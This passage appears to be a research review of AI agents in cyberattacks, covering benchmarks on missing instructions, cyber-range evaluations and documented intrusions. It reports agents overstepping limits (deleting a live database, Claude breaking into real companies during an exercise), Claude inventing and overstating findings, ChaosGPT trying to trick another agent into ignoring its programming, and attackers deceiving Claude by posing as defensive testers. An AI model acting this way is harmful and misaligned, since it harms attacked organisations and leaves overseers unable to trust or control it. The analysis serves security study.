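A clearer rule would classify an operation as Level 4 at most if someone who read only the configuration could name the organisation under attack. The third scenario would then be Level 4, and the wish for less freight traffic would remain Level 5. The rule needs one more distinction, because Level 4 currently covers both a single installation and a whole class of targets. An order to attack any bank in a certain country limits the system's options but lets it choose the victim, so it deserves its own level between 4 and 5.

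### What the instruction leaves out

An operator above Level 1 leaves some decisions to the system on purpose. Operators also leave gaps by accident, because they didn't think of something or took it for granted. An agent that reaches such a gap can ask, stop or guess. Two studies of ordinary, harmless tasks suggest that agents often guess, and that a missing limit is the gap an operator is least likely to notice.

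Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, gave agents 48 computer tasks, such as setting the permissions on a directory. Each task had a complete version and six others in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. Context here means information such as which data to use, and constraints are rules about what the agent may do. With five models, four scaffolds and three attempts at everything, the experiment came to 20,160 runs. These are the results for the complete version and for the versions in which something was missing:

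| What was missing | Runs that finished the task | Runs that kept to the constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% |
| The context | 21.0% | 91.9% |
| The constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% |

An operator soon notices if the goal is missing, because the work usually doesn't get done. Without the constraints, the agents finished the task as often as they had with them, but they broke a rule in every run they finished. The operator would have seen a completed task and might have had no reason to look further.

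The 4.7% measures how often agents stayed within an unstated limit by default. It does not measure disobedience, because nobody had given the agents the rules and the researchers had deliberately put forbidden tools within reach. When the instruction mentioned the constraints but left them ambiguous, agents complied in 46.6% of runs.

Agents could in principle close the gap by asking for clarification, but they seldom did. With three of the scaffolds, they asked in only about one in ten of the incomplete or ambiguous runs, and with the fourth in about a quarter. Huang and colleagues estimated that if those agents had received complete answers, compliance where the constraints were missing would have risen only from 4.7% to 9.4%, since an agent has no reason to ask about a rule it doesn't know exists.

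Ji and colleagues studied gaps in instructions, such as uncertainty about the target, that matter even more in an attack. They wrote 69 maintenance tasks for software systems, such as deleting an old branch of a project, and made 32 versions of each. The versions varied in how clearly they stated the intended action, how precisely they identified the object and how much damage a mistake could do. They tested five combinations of model and scaffold, with no human approving the actions.

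When the instruction identified the object exactly, the agent did the right thing and nothing more (a "safe success") in 67.9% of the runs in which it acted, and it acted on a wrong object in 9.6%. With the vaguest descriptions, which fitted several objects, safe successes fell to 8.6% of these runs and wrong targets rose to 75.1%. Even with those descriptions, the most cautious combination acted in 36.4% of all runs and the least cautious in 81.3%.

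The possible damage made almost no difference to whether agents acted. They did so in 65.5% of runs when the wording suggested a contained system and in 64.0% when it suggested a shared or live one. Whether an agent asked a question depended mainly on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38% of its runs with one scaffold and 45% with another, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in fewer than 2%. These rates may not hold for the strongest current models, since Haiku and one of the other two models tested were small, but the difference between models shows that developers can influence whether agents ask.

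A similar gap has caused serious damage outside a laboratory. In 2026 an agent was reportedly working on a test copy of the systems of PocketOS, whose software car-rental businesses rely on. The user meant the agent to stay there, but the instruction did not enforce that limit. Ji and colleagues report that the agent deleted the live database and its backups, which disrupted the rental businesses.

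In an attack, the missing limits may concern people the operator never considered. A group that wants to stop a freight company's bookings may not know that a hospital orders its medicines through the same system, or that the server also holds unrelated firms' data. If the instruction doesn't mention them, the agent has to infer a limit from its training or from what it finds on the network, and it may infer the wrong one. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into real companies during a security exercise, wrongly treating everything it could reach as part of the exercise. One of the companies happened to share its name with a fictional target, according to Anthropic's account as quoted by Willison (2026).

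Training can sometimes provide a limit that the agent's goal leaves out. Android Authority reports that another of Anthropic's models stopped when it identified the system it had entered as real. By then it had scanned around 9,000 online targets and compromised an organisation.

More detailed instructions would prevent some of these errors. Ji and colleagues recommend above all naming the exact object, because their agents coped better with a vague action when the object was unmistakable. But no operator can list every limit for an agent whose actions are hard to foresee, and operators delegate partly to avoid that effort. Some attackers will not want limits. A criminal may not care who else suffers, and a government might prefer a vague order if it wants to deny having chosen the victim.

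### ChaosGPT

ChaosGPT, the best-known agent with an openly hostile goal, did almost nothing. In April 2023 a user of AutoGPT, free software that had appeared the month before, gave the agent that name and told it to "destroy humanity", "establish global dominance" and "attain immortality". The user ran it in a mode that continues until the agent has achieved its goals, and posted a video of the result. These Level 5 goals were about as broad as possible. They named no particular victim or method, so the agent had to work out the rest.

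VICE's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* reports that ChaosGPT then looked for the most destructive weapons available. A web search led it to a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1961, and it tweeted about the bomb to attract followers interested in such weapons. It also set up a second agent to do more research, but that agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT tried and failed to deceive that agent into ignoring its programming, then went back to searching the web alone. When VICE reported on it, its only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

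In a second video, ChaosGPT reasoned that destroying humanity might require more power and resources than it had, so it would prioritize "more achievable" goals, starting with controlling people through manipulation, Futurism reported. It still had no effective way to carry out the new plan.

ChaosGPT had a hostile goal and was allowed to pursue it without a human, but it lacked the ability to achieve it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) attributes its failure to an inability to make long-term plans, hack into computers, or survive and spread. It ran on GPT-3.5, according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, though other accounts name the newer GPT-4. Even GPT-4 would probably not have helped much, because in preliminary tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), outside evaluators found early versions of it ineffective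 at copying themselves and acquiring resources without help.

ChaosGPT's goal, "destroy humanity", may have contributed to its failure. The goal gave the agent no obvious first step and no early result to check, and even much newer agents rarely finish a task when the instruction lacks a definite goal. But ChaosGPT also lacked the skill to break into a defended network, and a precise instruction could not have supplied it.

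Newer models have much more of that skill. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated intrusion, although it struggled against a well-protected network with active defenders. Anthropic gave selected companies access to the model so they could find and repair flaws in important software. An attacker could use the same skill to break into that software, and typing in a hostile goal takes no more effort than it did in 2023.

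## What have controlled tests shown?

In tests, the best AI agents can now take over a well-secured company network without human help. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models did so in every run they completed. In early 2024, the best agent could rarely exploit a flaw without a description of it. But AISI's network was a simulation that nobody was guarding, so the result doesn't show whether these models could get past active defenders.

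### Early experiments on known flaws

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, tested agents on 15 publicly known flaws that some users might not yet have repaired. Most were in websites and open-source software. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4 received the public description of each flaw and exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) at least once in five attempts. It succeeded in 40% of all attempts. Agents based on GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models exploited none of the flaws, and two conventional scanning programs also failed on all 15.

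Without the descriptions, the GPT-4 agent exploited only one of the 15 flaws (7%). It identified the right flaw in about a third of the cases but usually couldn't exploit it. The 87% success rate therefore applies to an attacker who reads about a new flaw and attacks before the victim installs the fix.

The experiment was small and may have overstated the agent's skill. The agent could search the web, and the security researcher Chris Rohlf objected that it might have found exploits that others had already published. Fang and colleagues did not release their prompt, so outsiders could not repeat the experiment exactly.

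Two months later, in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024) replaced the single agent with a planning agent and a team of specialists, each prepared for one type of flaw. In the first version of the paper, the team exploited 8 of 15 flaws without being given descriptions of them, and a single agent exploited 3. A flaw again counted as exploited if at least one of five attempts succeeded. Both used GPT-4, so the improvement came from the scaffold. The "zero-days" had become public after the model's training data ended, so they were new to the model, although the software's makers already knew about them.

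### From single challenges to whole networks

AISI has tested models' attack skills since 2023. Its narrower tests include capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden data. No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

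Such challenges test skills in isolation, but an intruder has to combine many steps across several machines. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. Over ten attempts, it completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

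A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed there in April, but it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the result is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model later completed both ranges.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
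|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, version tested in April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If the two versions of Mythos were equally good at The Last Ones, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes in about one comparison in four. Accounts also differ on the count for GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports two completions instead of three. The success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress, because no model had finished that range before.

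The narrow challenges had meanwhile become too easy to separate the best models. Digital Watch reports expert-level scores of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a smaller gap than the one between AISI's two published scores for Mythos. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes a similar problem with other tests. Mythos was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, but the benchmarks first used to compare them hardly showed the difference because both models scored close to the maximum.

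AISI's limits on tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) also lower scores. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task in the narrow tests that it uses to track progress over time, though Mythos Preview still solved all six of the longest tasks every time. On the ranges, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, and the models were still improving when they reached that limit. An attacker willing to pay for more would probably get further.

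However, the two ranges were easier to attack than a real company network. The agent started with access to the network, and the designers had built in a route to full control. There were no active defenders, and the agent was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Because neither range had active defenders, this evaluation does not support Csernatoni and Pawlak's statement that Mythos struggled against a network that did.

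### How well do agents cope with unfamiliar networks?

A test can also make an attack too easy if the agent already knows the network. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (Ondřej, Shin and colleagues, 2026) examined how much a very small change to the network matters. The researchers made six versions of NetSecGame, a simulated company network with 11 machines, changing only the numerical addresses of the machines and subnetworks. Agents trained on five versions and then attacked the sixth.

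Agents that had learned by trial and error to associate their actions with particular machines failed when the machines' addresses changed. The same attack would still have worked, but the agents could no longer identify which machines to target. Agents that represented machines by their role in the network did much better. Another group, which could keep learning in the new network, recovered part of the lost performance.

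Agents based on language models had the highest success rate in the sixth version, but they needed more computing power for each decision and sometimes kept repeating an action or proposing impossible ones. The result helps explain why language models changed this field, since an attack program that fails when an address changes is of little use outside the network it was trained on. The test doesn't show that language models can handle any unknown network, because the layout and the goal stayed the same and the researchers had switched off the simulated defender's ability to block connections.

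*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test with two parts. The first contains 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications: 18 zero-days, 56 that were already public and 36 that the researchers added. The second consists of eight simulated company networks with 156 machines, of which 113 are dead-end decoys. The agent starts with a foothold and has to spread from there.

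OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in the company's Codex scaffold, did best of the six systems. Given only a starting address, it solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks on average. The researchers then repeated the tests with hints that gave the location and type of each flaw in the web applications, and the layout and known weaknesses of the networks. The success rates rose to 33.0% and 46.3%, so information that a human expert might supply still made a large difference, although most tasks remained unsolved.

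Many of the failures came from poor exploration. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws that were two interactions away from an application's starting page but only 11% of those six away. Inside the networks, agents wasted effort on machines with no useful weakness. In one case they took over a company's internal wiki but failed to search it properly for the passwords that would have let them continue, although a human tester would usually look there first.

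The agents were also inconsistent. Over three attempts GPT-5.5 found 31 of the 110 web vulnerabilities, but only 17 of them more than once.

Liu and colleagues stopped every task after two hours. GPT-5.5's network attempts lasted 85 minutes on average, and some might have succeeded with more time. The limit also makes these scores hard to compare with AISI's newest results, in which the fastest successful run took more than five hours.

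### Zero Energy

Zero Energy is the hardest range that AISI has built. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that it took five months to design, build and secure. AISI worked with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The network follows many practices that security specialists recommend. The builders did not plant a route to full control, so any route that an agent found was one they had overlooked.

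| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin adds that the models formed hypotheses, tested them and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

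Succeeding in all 12 runs doesn't prove that the model always succeeds, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would do the same in about one in 20 sets of 12 runs. At these prices, though, the difference between 78% and 100% hardly matters to an attacker. At 78%, a success would cost about $215 on average, assuming that failed runs cost as much as successful ones.

Two features of the test made the models look more dangerous than they would be in ordinary use. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block requests to help with attacks. A mistake in the network's configuration also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Real networks contain configuration mistakes too, so the result is still informative, but the error weakens the claim that the model defeated a well-secured network.

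Configuration errors can also make a test harder than its designers intended. In the July 2026 test in which agents acted against real people and organisations, AISI found that some runs had a faulty instruction that misled the agent into treating the task as impossible to solve within the rules. Such runs are useful for learning how an agent behaves when it appears to have no legitimate option, but they provide little evidence of its skill.

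### Tests on real software

A simulated network may contain weaknesses that real products don't have. Irregular, a security company, avoids this problem in its FrontierCyber tests by using current software and hardware with no planted flaws. The agent gets a concrete objective and must find its own way to achieve it, sometimes through a zero-day. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, based on work with OpenAI, reports results from these tests and two other sets.

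| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real products, "easy" | 14% | 63% |
| Real products, "medium" | 15% | 30% |
| Real products, "hard" | 17% | 39% |
| Real products, "elite" | 0% | 0% |
| Multi-stage operations | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: attacking a simulated network | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |

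GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges on real products, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system that could give an attacker access to the data on the server. Another was in a common web browser. In that test Irregular had turned off one of the browser's main protections, so the flaw alone would not normally be enough to take over a user's browser. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the products' makers.

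The difficulty labels are predictions, and they don't match the results well. Both models did better on "hard" challenges than on "medium" ones. The "elite" label seems more meaningful, because neither model solved any challenge at that level. Irregular also reports that no attacks succeeded against fully hardened targets.

That doesn't contradict the Zero Energy result, even though AISI's network had strong security controls. Even when each product in a network is hard to break, there can be weaknesses in how the products are connected or in who has access to what, and an intruder may need only one.

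A different problem with tests on known flaws is that models may have learned about the flaws in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for developing exploits. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, it scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, so memory may not explain the whole difference. But the 39% score is more relevant to attacks on up-to-date software.

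### Would defenders stop the attack?

None of these tests reproduces a real attack completely. The omissions differ from one test to another:

| Test | What the agent faces | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag challenges | One small system with a weakness | Combining many steps; defenders |
| The Last Ones and Cooling Tower | A weakly secured network with a planted route | Getting into the network; defenders; any penalty for alarms |
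| NetSecGame | A simplified network with new addresses | Real software; an active defender |
| AgentCyberRange | Real applications, and networks full of decoys | Attacks longer than two hours; human defenders |
| FrontierCyber | Current products with no planted flaw | An operation across a whole organisation |
| Zero Energy | A well-secured network with no planted route | A security team watching the network |

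AgentCyberRange comes closest to including a defence that reacts. Some of its networks run antivirus software, and in selected ones a defending AI agent responds to suspicious activity, such as repeated failed logins. The attacking agents often adapted when antivirus software removed one of their files. But they repeatedly triggered decoy systems and left warnings in the logs, which could have exposed a real attack.

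Irregular's results also suggest that skill at breaking in can grow without a matching improvement in staying unnoticed. GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at nearly everything except evasion, where it scored one percentage point higher. The evidence is thin, because evasion is only one of three categories in a set of 22 short tasks.

But faster attacks also leave defenders less time to notice them. Suppose, for illustration, that a security team has an independent 5% chance of noticing an intruder each hour. An attack lasting 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median time on Zero Energy, would go unnoticed 11% of the time. An attack lasting 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median, would go unnoticed 45% of the time, and one as short as the fastest run 76% of the time. A model could therefore become much harder to catch through speed alone. In practice, a faster agent may produce more detectable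 activity per hour, which would reduce this advantage.

Many small organisations have nobody watching their networks at night, and some have nobody watching at all, so warnings may go unanswered. A test without defenders may be fairly realistic for them. The results are least informative about banks, large technology companies and government agencies, which can afford a team that responds within minutes.

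Tests also remove the consequences of failure. After a failed run, the researchers reset the network and start again. A real attacker who fails may lose a zero-day, because the victim can report it and the software's maker can fix it. Investigators may also seize the attacker's computers or identify the people behind them. These risks matter most to states and skilled criminals, who have expensive tools and long-term access to protect. The tests are more realistic for an attacker who rents a few computers and doesn't mind losing them.

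Real attackers have some advantages that few tests include. They can buy stolen passwords, deceive employees or wait months for a new flaw to appear. Most also don't need to get into one particular network, as an agent in a range does. A criminal who wants money can try a thousand companies and concentrate on the weakest.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

AISI switches off models' safeguards in its tests. Developers of closed models do not let the public do this, but users of an open-weight model can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the model after release.

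Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). AISI's July estimate of four to seven months was based partly on 70 narrow tasks, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. On those tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that February.

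Such an estimate can hide large differences between tasks, because a model may match an older rival on short challenges and still fall behind on long attacks. In July AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It was well below the newest closed models both at developing exploits and on The Last Ones, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). At the time, AISI warned that its estimate did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump Mythos Preview had made in the spring.

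AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot's next model largely matched Anthropic's on three new ranges with stronger security than the older ones. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Mythos 5 dates from June 2026, and Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro about five months later, in November.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. If open-weight models continue to lag by four to seven months, one with similar skill would appear between about March and June 2027.

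## What attacks on real targets have been documented?

People have used AI agents to break into companies and government agencies since 2025. In the best-documented case, an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, the agent did most of the work but a person approved the main steps. In November 2026 Google reported that attackers were running a system that finds and exploits flaws without anyone's approval. The public evidence does not show whether an agent has carried out any theft from beginning to end without human help.

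What outsiders can learn about an attack depends on who discovered it. An AI developer can read everything its model did, but not what the attackers did without the model. A victim can measure the damage but often can't tell whether a person or an agent made the decisions. Researchers who find an attacker's server may see the tools and the stolen data without a record of which tool was used to steal which data.

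### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using its model Claude to spy on other organisations. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against roughly 30 targets in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. In the ten days after it noticed the spying, the company banned the accounts it identified, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

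The group's own software connected Claude to security tools, most of which anyone can download. Claude examined the targets' systems, found weaknesses, got in and collected passwords. It then moved to other machines and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. It kept records throughout, so an operator could resume after a break or hand the work to a colleague.

People made only a few of the decisions themselves. They chose the targets and decided whether to go from reconnaissance to a break-in, whether Claude could use stolen passwords to get further into a network, and which data to take and keep. This took them little time. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. The operator approved the break-in only after Claude had tested its exploit against the target. In another sequence, Claude copied and analysed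 a database for two to six hours, and the person spent five to twenty minutes on it.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work independently, based on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the pattern of activity. At the peak there were thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than any person could type. Claude also took in far more data than it produced as text, which suggests it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining to a person what to do next.

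Anthropic estimates that human effort made up 10–20% of the whole campaign, but its published account gives no formula, so nobody outside the company can recalculate the figure. The times given for the two sequences allow a rough check. If the short times belong together and the long times belong together, the person accounts for 3–5% of the working time. Pairing the person's longest time with the AI's shortest raises this to about 14%. Choosing targets and setting up each operation could explain why the estimate for the whole campaign is higher.

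A better reason to treat the 80–90% estimate with caution is that Anthropic sees only what passes through Claude. If members of the group also worked by hand or with another company's model, the AI's true share was different. Anthropic found signs that the group passed its access on to other teams after the first intrusions, and the estimate omits any work those teams did without Claude. The speed of the requests shows that software was sending them, but not that Claude was making choices, since an ordinary script can also send several per second. The evidence that Claude was making choices comes from the tasks themselves, such as working out which stolen password opened which system.

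The share of the work that Claude did is also a poor measure of who controlled the attack. Even after Claude had spent hours preparing an intrusion, an operator could have ended it by withholding an approval that took two minutes to give.

Claude's errors probably kept people involved. It frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The password errors are easier to fix, because an agent can try a password itself. It is harder to test whether a document is secret or valuable, so a spy agency may want a person to review documents for some time yet.

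Several security specialists questioned the account when it appeared. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that it contained no indicators of compromise, technical traces such as network addresses that help other organisations recognise the same attacker. He also expected existing defences to detect the kind of freely available tools the group had used. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get these models to do things that nobody else could.

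Beaumont's first objection still holds. Without such traces or the names of victims, outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for the number of intrusions and the Chinese connection. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the story, since its account recommends AI for defence. Tentler's doubt is less persuasive now. Anthropic says the operators posed as employees of security firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive tests. Later models have also done much harder things in tests than Anthropic described.

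The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large international group of experts published in February 2026, states that no attack was known to have been autonomous from start to finish. This is consistent with Anthropic's account, in which the operators had to approve the break-ins.

### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

The next case involved a simpler goal and less supervision. On 8 September 2026, Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers, reported that someone had used a group of AI agents to steal thousands of passwords and other account credentials. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the theft took less than six hours. Investigators from Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, suspect that the attacker wanted money.

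The attacker broke into one organisation's cloud computers, then assembled the agents from a coding chatbot and a set of written instructions. The agents followed prepared playbooks for finding and collecting credentials. They solved technical problems and did some of the work of hiding the attack without an operator.

The human was involved mostly at the start, choosing the kind of attack and writing or obtaining the playbooks. The agents then dealt with whatever the search found. Like the extortionist who used Claude Code, the operator seems to have specified the method in some detail but done little to choose the victims.

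Six hours is fast compared with the three-day average that Ee and colleagues reported for human attackers. But the comparison may overstate the agents' advantage, because the six hours may not include the first break-in, and collecting passwords is easier than finding one valuable document.

The theft is well supported because Mandiant investigated the campaign directly. The public account includes much less about the people behind it, and it doesn't establish whether an agent helped with the first break-in or how closely the attacker supervised the rest of the campaign.

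Google did not treat the case as fully autonomous, and said in the same report that it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets, though others were trying to build one. SiliconANGLE describes a suspected Chinese espionage group that used Google's model Gemini to design an automated system for the early stages of an intrusion. Google disabled the group's accounts and other assets before it got further. Cybersecurity Dive, reporting on the same findings, describes a China-linked group that built an automated system for breaking in and for the work that follows. These may be two different groups.

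### exploit_agent

Ten weeks later, on 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that agentic activity had crossed "a significant threshold". The main evidence, of a kind Google had previously lacked, was a system that it named exploit_agent.

The system finds flaws by using the patches that software makers release to fix them. The changes in the code can reveal where the flaw was, which puts anyone who has not yet installed the patch at greater risk. Riley (2026) explains in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that exploit_agent continuously compares popular web software before and after each patch. When it identifies a likely flaw, it drafts an exploit and runs it automatically. It uses several models, some from leading AI companies and some that run on local machines. The GPT-4 agent that Fang and colleagues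 tested in 2024 usually needed a description of the flaw, but exploit_agent can work from the patch itself.

Investigators found the system, along with data from victims, on a server that its operator had left exposed to the internet. Most of the evidence about the targets points to French websites in media, entertainment and education. The operator's purpose is unclear.

Google named no group or state. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that the link to Russian speakers rests on comments in the code. One is an instruction to enter the access keys for the AI models in a configuration file and "not in the chat", as Riley quotes it. That sounds like a chatbot's advice to the person it was writing the program for. If so, the comment shows which language that person used with the chatbot, but not where they live or whether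 they later ran the attacks.

Otto writes that the attack had no human in the loop "at any stage of the intrusion". But in the statement he quotes, Google says only that attackers had fully automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation", the steps that get an attacker in. The server held separate scripts for later steps, including exploring a victim's network, guessing passwords and removing hidden access left by rival attackers, and a person could have run any of these.

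The stolen data is good evidence that whoever used the server broke into real websites, and that exploit_agent probably worked. It is weaker evidence that exploit_agent did everything alone, because the attackers could also have got in with the password-guessing scripts. A log that followed one victim from the software repair to the theft would settle the question.

People also had to build the system, pay for the models and decide which software to watch. The system was no less autonomous after launch, but these decisions affect how much of the choice of victims was the agent's. If the operator gave it a list of French websites, it chose only when and how to attack them. If it searched for any site with a flaw it could exploit, the French victims may just be sites that happened to use the software.

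The system has obvious weaknesses. Riley says that unsupervised attack agents leave many traces, which makes them easier to detect for now. This is consistent with Irregular's tests, in which GPT-6 Astra showed no progress on evasion. Many AI-written exploits also fail. Otto reports that most of the hundreds that appeared after one set of repairs in October did not work. However, a system that runs all day can keep trying after many failures if its operator doesn't mind leaving traces.

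The other attacks in Google's November findings were less automated. One attacker used CAIRN, a free framework of several agents, in an intrusion against the US aerospace sector. Another ran a modified version of a similar framework, PentAGI, between late August and early October to look for weaknesses in organisations across Asia. Riley says these frameworks automate separate steps of an intrusion.

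Less autonomous attacks can do more damage. The security company GreyNoise tracked a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations, and believes the attackers used language models to write their exploits. An attacker who uses a model only to prepare an exploit can still launch it at a great many targets.

### Four breaches in Switzerland

On 24 November 2026, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced the country's first confirmed attacks with AI agents. The NCSC's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* reports that the victims included operators of critical infrastructure in at least two sectors. Two days later, the centre's director, Florian Schütz, said in a broadcast interview that there had been five attacks and that four had succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Three of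 the five targeted infrastructure operators, and two of those succeeded, so both attacks on other organisations must also have succeeded.

The centre's first notice said that the agents had broken into the victims' systems in every case known at the time. Neither the notice nor the interview explains the change. The simplest explanation is that the centre received a report of a failed attack between the notice and the interview.

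The agents' success rate could be far lower than four in five, because the victims came forward voluntarily. An organisation is much more likely to notice and report a break-in than an attempt that its defences stopped, and even if it notices a failed attempt, it may see no sign that an agent was responsible. If agents had attacked a hundred Swiss companies and failed at 96, the centre could easily have received the same five reports.

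The attackers and their goals are unknown, as is the human role in these attacks. The notice describes attacks carried out "with the assistance of an AI agent", which suggests that people took part. It also says this type of tool independently looks for weaknesses, chooses its methods, evaluates the results and plans the next steps. Both descriptions would be accurate if a person picked the victims and left the rest to the agent.

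The agents do not appear to have needed unusual skill. The Swiss NCSC says typical ways in include easily guessed passwords and publicly known flaws. *Swiss cyber chief* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the agency's head as saying that agents "cannot get into a system" without a flaw. Human attackers also need a flaw, and most large networks have one. Unlike a human, an agent can look for flaws in many places at once and switch methods when a defence responds.

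Nobody has reported major disruption from the Swiss attacks. In the first half of 2026, groups aligned with Iran tampered with fuel tank gauges in the United States, but *TrendAI Reports Nation State Activity in H1 2026 APT Activity Roundup* (2026), from the security company Trend Micro, describes those as hands-on attacks by people.

Two other governments published similar findings in the same week, according to The Hacker News. Italy's incident-response team described cases it had observed itself, in which agents broke into many systems within a few hours. The British NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Some made online services unavailable, and others gave the attackers a foothold for further activity by agents. These reports make the Swiss account more credible, but the Swiss agency is in regular contact with foreign partners, so the three agencies may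 have influenced each other's reading of the evidence.

The Swiss notice also states that the number of attack agents accessible over the internet has almost doubled since October 2026. It gives two free tools, ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI, as examples but does not link either to the five attacks. The Hacker News interprets the figure as a count of available tools. It could instead be a count of running copies, which would fit the agency's conclusion that more people are using the tools.

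### CyberStrikeAI and the attacks on Japan

One of those tools had already appeared in an investigation in Japan. In October 2026, Trend Micro examined three servers that attackers had left exposed, and published the results in *ARTEXだけではない* ("Not only ARTEX", 2026). The three operations used very different amounts of AI, and Trend Micro found no evidence that the same people ran them.

The attacker in the most automated of these attacks used CyberStrikeAI, a free program for testing an organisation's defences. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports that the program divided the work among 44 agents. They covered every stage from reconnaissance to stealing data and writing reports, and could produce fake login pages in Japanese. The number of agents shows how finely the software divides the work, but indicates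 little about the size or skill of the operation.

Trend Micro identified at least 19 organisations that the platform targeted within a short period in October, at least 16 of them in Japan. The platform left a report on each in the same format, with an index of the evidence. Trend Micro concluded that a structured process had produced these files, rather than an operator taking notes along the way. The files are good evidence of automation, but they don't show who chose the organisations, and the models behind the agents are unknown.

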